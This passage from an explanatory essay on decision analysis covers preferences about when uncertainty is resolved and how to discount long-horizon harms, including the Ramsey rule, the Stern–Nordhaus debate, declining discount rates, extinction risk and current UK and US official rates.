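The prospect of learning more can also affect what people do beforehand. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, shows that it discourages a completely irreversible choice, since waiting keeps open options that may prove better once the information arrives. In Epstein's model of saving, however, the prospect of earlier news can either raise or lower first-period spending, depending on the person's preferences, even though spending less would also keep options open.

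### Wanting to know for its own sake

The delay premium measures only the value of early news for planning. *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty* (Ergin and Sarver, 2015) gives the example of a person who may get a promotion with a large raise in several years. If she learns today that she will get it, she can save less or borrow more, but if she has no savings and can't borrow, the news doesn't let her spend more today. She might still want to know, and Kreps and Porteus allow for this preference.

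Some people would rather learn an outcome later than sooner. Chew and Epstein (1989), in *The Structure of Preferences and Attitudes towards the Timing of the Resolution*, describe a doctoral student about to leave for a month in France, already paid for, who can learn an exam result before or after the trip. They regard either choice as rational.

It is hard to say how much weight an analyst should give such feelings. *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* (Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki, 2014) examined a family of models, based on Kreps and Porteus's work, that economists use to explain asset prices. With typical settings, the models imply that people would give up 25–30% of their consumption, now and in every later period, to have all risk about it resolved within a month. That seems far too high, especially as it excludes any planning value, since the risk concerns consumption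 itself and not income. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Meissner and Pfeiffer in which roughly 40% of participants were indifferent to when uncertainty was resolved. Among the participants, the premiums the model predicted correlated negatively with those Meissner and Pfeiffer measured.

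Smith therefore has good reason not to follow the economists who proposed applying Kreps and Porteus's formulas directly to income. Smith's own objection is that doing so is generally inconsistent with expected utility for consumption. If a client values knowing early for its own sake, the analyst can ask about that separately.

### When the simple procedure is good enough

Howard's procedure never undervalues a project because uncertainty is resolved late. In Smith's model, the delay premium for any risk-averse person is zero if they learn everything before making any spending decisions, and otherwise it lowers the project's value. So if Howard's procedure favours declining over every risky alternative, the analyst doesn't need to account for the delay. If it favours a risky project, accounting for the delay could change the choice.

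Smith expects the largest errors when the risks are substantial compared with the person's risk tolerance and the delays are long. A rough formula can help an analyst judge this. For a small gamble, the risk premium is about the variance of the NPV divided by 2R. With an endless horizon, a delay of t years divides R by (1 + d)^t, so

Delay premium ≈ risk premium × [(1 + d)^t − 1]

For drilling now, this gives 8% of $23,322, or about $1,870, not far from the actual $1,540. The estimate is much too high for the ten-year coin (about $129,600 instead of $56,200) because the possible win is several times the effective tolerance. But an estimate that large clearly signals that the analyst should do the full calculation.

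For many ordinary investments the correction is tiny. The earlier investment, with yearly payments of either $60,000 or $50,000, was worth $1,408 to an investor with a risk tolerance of $50,000. If the investor has to wait a year to learn which amount the payments will be, the endless-horizon rule lowers this value to about $1,366, a difference of $42 that will usually matter less than uncertainty about the probabilities.

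An analyst should be more careful when comparing projects whose uncertainty is resolved at different times, such as a property whose sale price is already agreed and a drug whose trial will take eight years. The simple procedure leaves out the drug's main disadvantage for someone who has to plan their spending, which is the long wait for the result. The endless-horizon rule is easy to add to an existing decision tree, but a person or fund with only a few years left to spend the money needs the full sum of period tolerances instead.

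Smith's repair also assumes exponential utility and free borrowing at a known rate. When these assumptions are poor approximations and the stakes are high, the analyst may have to model spending explicitly. Smith and Keeney (2005), in *Your Money or Your Life*, do this for decisions about health and safety, where a person is uncertain about both income and health and can adjust their spending over time.

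## Discounting over long horizons and catastrophic risks

At a constant discount rate, $1 million of harm in 100 years has a present value of about $370,000 at 1%, $52,000 at 3% and $1,150 at 7%. For the two-year investments considered so far, a wrong rate might misstate the NPV by a few thousand dollars. Over a century, using 7% instead of 1% reduces the present value by a factor of more than 300, so how the rate is chosen matters a great deal.

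An investor with a good bank can take the discount rate from the bank, but few assets offer a known return for as long as a century. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the UK Treasury, lists yields on inflation-protected British government bonds only up to 40 years, where the yield is 2.0%. Housing prices provide rare evidence about longer horizons. *Very Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel, 2015) compares the prices of British and Singaporean homes owned outright with those of similar homes on long leases. Buyers paid over 10% less for a 100-year lease than for outright ownership, which implies a discount rate below 2.6% for rents a century away.

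Even with a suitable account, somebody would have to deposit the money now, and three or four generations would have to leave it alone. An investor who borrows against next year's income repays the loan personally, but when a government accepts a harm in 2126 to save money in 2026, one group gets the money and another suffers the harm. The deposit helps the second group only if someone actually makes it.

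In *On Making Life and Death Decisions* (1980), Howard developed methods for putting a money value on small risks of death, and held that only the person at risk, or that person's agent, may ethically use them. He was writing about people who can give or refuse consent, so applying the principle to people not yet born is an inference. A strict version seems too strong because nobody born in 2100 can appoint an agent today, so it would forbid using the methods even to justify a flood barrier that protects them. A weaker version is easier to accept. Under it, a sum that a government calculates for a future harm is the government's own present equivalent, and the government shouldn't describe it as what the victims would have agreed to.

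### The Ramsey rule

Without a bank to supply the rate, economists usually build it from reasons for giving less weight to later money. The standard formula is the Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey:

d = δ + η × g

Here d is the discount rate and g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person. *Pure time preference*, δ, is the yearly rate at which one discounts wellbeing only because it comes later. The *elasticity of marginal utility*, η, is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when a person's consumption rises by 1%.

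Freeman and Groom recommend an η of 1.25 for Britain. An extra pound then counts about 2.4 times as much for one person as for another with twice the income. The same reasoning applies between generations. If consumption grows by 1.5% a year, people in 100 years will consume about 4.4 times as much as people do now, and an extra pound will be worth about 16% of what it is worth today, even without any impatience. A δ of 0.5%, which Freeman and Groom also recommend, reduces the 16% to about 9%.

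The growth term is negative when consumption shrinks. If consumption fell by 0.5% a year and δ were zero, the discount rate would be about −0.6%, so a dollar for our poorer descendants would count for more than a dollar now.

It also applies poorly to things that don't become more plentiful as people get richer, such as Howard's national parkland. Freeman and Groom would keep the ordinary discount rate for these and raise their price over time, by default as fast as income grows. With 1.5% income growth and a 3% discount rate, a day's hiking worth $100 today would count for about $23 if it took place in 100 years, compared with about $5 if its price stayed fixed.

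### Whether later wellbeing should count for less

Ramsey thought δ should be zero. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), he called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of the imagination.

Cowen and Parfit (1992) give the fullest case for this view in *Against the Social Discount Rate*. They consider the usual reasons for discounting, which are that later benefits are less certain, later people will probably be richer, and money invested now earns a return. These are good reasons when they apply, but an analyst can account for each one separately, and none of them grows steadily with time. To show how strange the remaining preference for earlier benefits would seem to later people, they imagine a 21-year-old who must die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second dessert. Because discounting compounds, a rate of 5% a year makes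 one death next year count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years.

One objection is that people may care more about their children than about distant strangers. Cowen and Parfit allow some partiality, but it doesn't shrink by a fixed percentage every year, and it is a poor excuse for causing serious harm. Kenneth Arrow raised a harder problem in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999). If every later generation counts equally and investment pays well, the present generation may have to save an enormous share of its income. Cowen and Parfit would directly limit how much any generation must sacrifice. That seems better than using a positive δ for the same purpose, which would also reduce the weight of future harms that cost very little to prevent.

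### Stern and Nordhaus

This disagreement became important for policy after the *Stern Review* (2006), a report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. Stern used a δ of 0.1% and an η of 1. With growth of about 1.3%, the discount rate is 1.4%, and $1 million of damage in 100 years is equivalent to about $249,000 today. The review called for large, immediate cuts in emissions.

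In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), William Nordhaus replied that the parameters should together match the returns people actually earn and demand. He used a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2, which with 2% growth give a discount rate of 5.5%. At that rate, the same damage counts for about $4,700 today.

Nordhaus then put Stern's values into his own climate model, and the best carbon tax for 2015 rose from about $35 per ton of carbon to about $360. In another run he kept Stern's δ but raised η to 3, so that the model again matched market returns, and the tax fell back to about $36. So someone can reject pure time preference and still favour a modest tax, if they are reluctant enough to take from a poorer generation to benefit a richer one.

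Nordhaus also tested Stern's parameters on a hypothetical climate defect that would cost 0.1% of world consumption every year from 2200 onwards. Under those parameters, people today should give up 56% of one year's consumption to prevent it. Raising δ to 1.5% while leaving η at 1 reduces this to about 0.4%. Most readers will find 56% too high, but the loss never ends, and it is unclear how reliable anyone's intuition about such a sum is.

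Market returns are evidence of how living people trade their own money, but they can't settle how much those people owe to others. They do matter for choosing how to help. If ordinary investments earn 5.5% and a sea wall earns 3%, descendants would be better off with the investments. This requires that someone passes the investments on and that money can replace what the sea destroys, and neither is safe to assume over a century.

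### When the rate itself is uncertain

An analyst who can't decide between 1% and 7% can treat the rate as one more uncertainty. In Howard's order, each scenario is a time stream with its own rate, so the analyst discounts first and averages afterwards. At even odds, the $1 million of harm has an average present value of about $185,400. A single rate of 1.7% gives the same figure. Averaging the two rates first would give 4%, and a present value of only $19,800. (The plain average suits a government, for which $1 million is a small stake. A family trust with a risk tolerance of $200,000 that had to bear the whole loss would value it at about −$260,500.)

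The single rate that matches the average depends on the horizon:

| Years ahead | Equivalent single rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 1.7% |
| 200 | 1.4% |

If the discount rate could be either 1% or 7%, the effective rate falls as the horizon lengthens because the 7% scenario soon contributes almost nothing to the average discount factor, which then depends almost entirely on the 1% scenario. Martin Weitzman made this argument in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), and it became a leading case for official discount rates that decline with the horizon.

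The equivalent rate declines only if the uncertainty is about a lasting condition. If chance picked 1% or 7% afresh every year, the high and low years would mostly offset each other, the equivalent rate would stay at 3.9%, and the harm would count for about $21,500. Freeman and Groom found that British consumption from 1830 to 2025 varied too little, and its ups and downs were too brief, for the standard model to produce much of a decline. They got a larger decline only by allowing for uncertainty about which long-run growth regime the economy is in, and even then their risk-free rate falls by only 0.75 percentage points over 100 years.

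Christian Gollier objected in 2004 that the same beliefs can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose the analyst compounds today's money forward instead of discounting the harm back to the present. A dollar grows to $2.70 at 1% or $868 at 7%, an average of about $435. By this calculation, about $2,300 now offsets the $1 million, which corresponds to a rate of 6.3%. The rate *rises* with the horizon.

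Gollier and Weitzman (2010) resolved the puzzle together in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?* The forward calculation adds up dollars from two futures as if a dollar were worth the same in both. With logarithmic utility and sensible saving, people in the 7% future would consume about 321 times as much as people in the 1% future, so an extra dollar would be worth 1/321 as much to them. Weighting the two outcomes accordingly gives

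(321 × $2.70 + 1 × $868)/322 ≈ $5.39

A dollar today then offsets $5.39 of harm, so $1 million of harm counts for about $185,400, as before. Other utility functions change the figure, but Gollier and Weitzman show that the long-run rate still declines towards its lowest possible value.

### Extinction is not impatience

If humanity dies out in the next 100 years, nobody will be there to suffer the $1 million harm. This is a reason to give the harm less weight, but it has nothing to do with impatience, so in decision analysis it belongs in the probabilities. Suppose the chance of extinction is 1% a year, which is far higher than most estimates but keeps the example simple. The chance of surviving the century is about 36.6%. At a 2% discount rate, the harm has a present value of about $138,000 if people survive, so its expected present value is about $50,500.

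An analyst could get almost the same number by leaving extinction out of the probabilities and raising the rate to 3%. Keeping extinction in the probabilities and also raising the rate gives about $19,000, which counts the risk twice. The mistake is easy to make because, as Webb (2026) points out in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*, a schedule of discount factors has the same mathematical form as a set of probabilities.

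When a decision could change the risk of extinction, it is better to include that risk in the probabilities than in the discount rate. A programme that cuts the yearly chance of extinction from 0.2% to 0.1% raises the chance of surviving the century from about 82% to 90%. An analyst who builds a fixed extinction risk into the discount rate leaves this benefit out of the comparison.

Official and academic rates have often mixed the two. Stern's δ of 0.1% was an allowance for extinction and implies an almost 10% chance of it within a century. Britain's former 3.5% rate included 1% for catastrophic risk. If that 1% were only for extinction, it would imply a 63% chance within a century, but according to Freeman and Groom it covered existential risk, individual mortality and projects becoming obsolete, in unspecified amounts. They would keep the 1% and redefine it as an adjustment for benefits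 that rise and fall with the economy.

Market rates may already include some extinction risk. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates* that people who expect either extinction or explosive growth from advanced AI have less reason to save, which should raise long-term real interest rates. An analyst who takes the rate from bonds and then adds a probability of extinction could therefore count part of that risk twice. How much is double-counted is hard to know, because hopes of growth also raise the rate. The risk of disasters that people survive lowers it, because savings are most valuable in hard times. Freeman and Groom subtract half a percentage point for such disasters.

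### Losses too large for discounting to tame

Weitzman's "dismal theorem", from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), concerns losses whose probability falls slowly as they get worse (a *fat tail*). If the probability falls slowly enough, and the value of extra consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, the expected value of a little more future consumption is infinite.

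A simple example has the same structure. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster in which consumption falls to a half of today's level with probability 1/2, to a quarter with probability 1/4, to an eighth with probability 1/8, and so on. With an η of 2, in the first three cases an extra dollar is worth 4, 16 and 64 times as much as it is today. The disaster therefore adds 0.01 × (2 + 4 + 8 + …) to the expected value of an extra dollar, and this sum has no limit. Discounting at 7% for a century divides every term by 868, but ten doublings multiply a term by 1,024, so the discounted sum has no limit either.

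Nordhaus (2011) replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the theorem holds only in the special case where the tail is very fat, aversion to risk is strong as consumption nears zero, and society can't learn of the danger in time to act. The reply is persuasive against the theorem's infinite result, because a society can't pay more than it has, so its certain equivalent for any gamble must be finite.

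Even with the infinity removed, the answer still depends on the worst case the analyst allows. In the example, the sum is about 20 if consumption can't fall below about a thousandth of today's level, but about 21,000 if the limit is a millionth. This roughly thousandfold difference is larger than the difference between discounting at 1% and at 7% for a century, so the worst cases may need more attention than the discount rate in a decision about catastrophes.

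### Official rates in late 2026

The UK's headline discount rate is 3% after inflation. The Treasury cut it from 3.5% following Freeman and Groom's review. It updated *The Green Book* (2013), its manual for appraising public spending, on 28 October 2026. In the review, the 3% consists of 2% for time and 1% for risk. An analyst following Howard would use only the 2%, because his method handles risk preference in a separate step.

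For longer horizons, Freeman and Groom recommended discount rates of 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% for years 76 to 125. Under that schedule, £1 million of harm in 100 years has a present value of about £78,000, compared with £51,000 under the old one. They proposed rates 1.5 points lower for projects whose benefits come mainly in disasters, such as pandemic preparedness, which would raise the figure to about £339,000. Beyond 125 years, they would replace the schedule with a direct analysis of welfare. The University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

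Freeman and Groom also advised the Treasury to stop testing results at other discount rates, and to have undiscounted benefits reported year by year for projects that affect later generations. The yearly figures would be useful, but Howard's test of varying the rate seems worth keeping too, especially as Freeman and Groom describe long-term appraisals as hypersensitive to the rate.

The cut changed the stated cost of commitments the government had already made. In UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), an MP asked how the cut affected the cost of Britain's 99-year agreement with Mauritius. Uma Kumaran replied for the Foreign Office that the payments were still worth £101 million a year in today's money and that only the discount rate had changed. If the payments were level and discounted at a single rate throughout, their present value would rise from about £2.8 billion at 3.5% to about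 £3.2 billion at 3%.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the discount rates for evaluating regulations. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, OMB's 2023 guidance lowered the default rate from 3% to 2%. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that OMB rescinded that guidance in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. Under that version, agencies should show results at both 3% and 7%, and may add a lower rate when a rule affects later generations. OMB (2026) sets separate rates, between 3.4% and 4.1% before adjusting for inflation, for leasing and cost-effectiveness studies. These rates do not apply to regulations or to benefit-cost analysis of public investment.

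Constant and declining rates differ in their consistency over time as well as in the weight they give to distant harms. Webb considers an institution that keeps one discount schedule while its officials and their tastes change, and proves that only a constant rate satisfies "time tradeoff consistency". Roughly, this condition requires that two future periods with equal weight today still have equal weight when officials look again later.

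Freeman and Groom's schedule fails this condition. Suppose a government must choose between £100 million of benefits in 40 years and £130 million in 50 years. The ten years between them fall in the 2.5% band, so the later benefit is worth slightly more. Twenty years later, the two dates are 20 and 30 years away, so the 3% band applies and the government prefers the earlier benefit, even though it has learned nothing new.

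This is a problem with applying a declining schedule mechanically, but it is a weaker objection to Weitzman's reason for the decline. If rates decline because nobody yet knows which growth regime will hold, the government should learn something in those 20 years and revise the schedule. The UK has committed to reviewing its rate every five years. An analyst can also avoid the problem by keeping the growth scenarios separate, with a constant rate in each, and updating their probabilities as evidence comes in.
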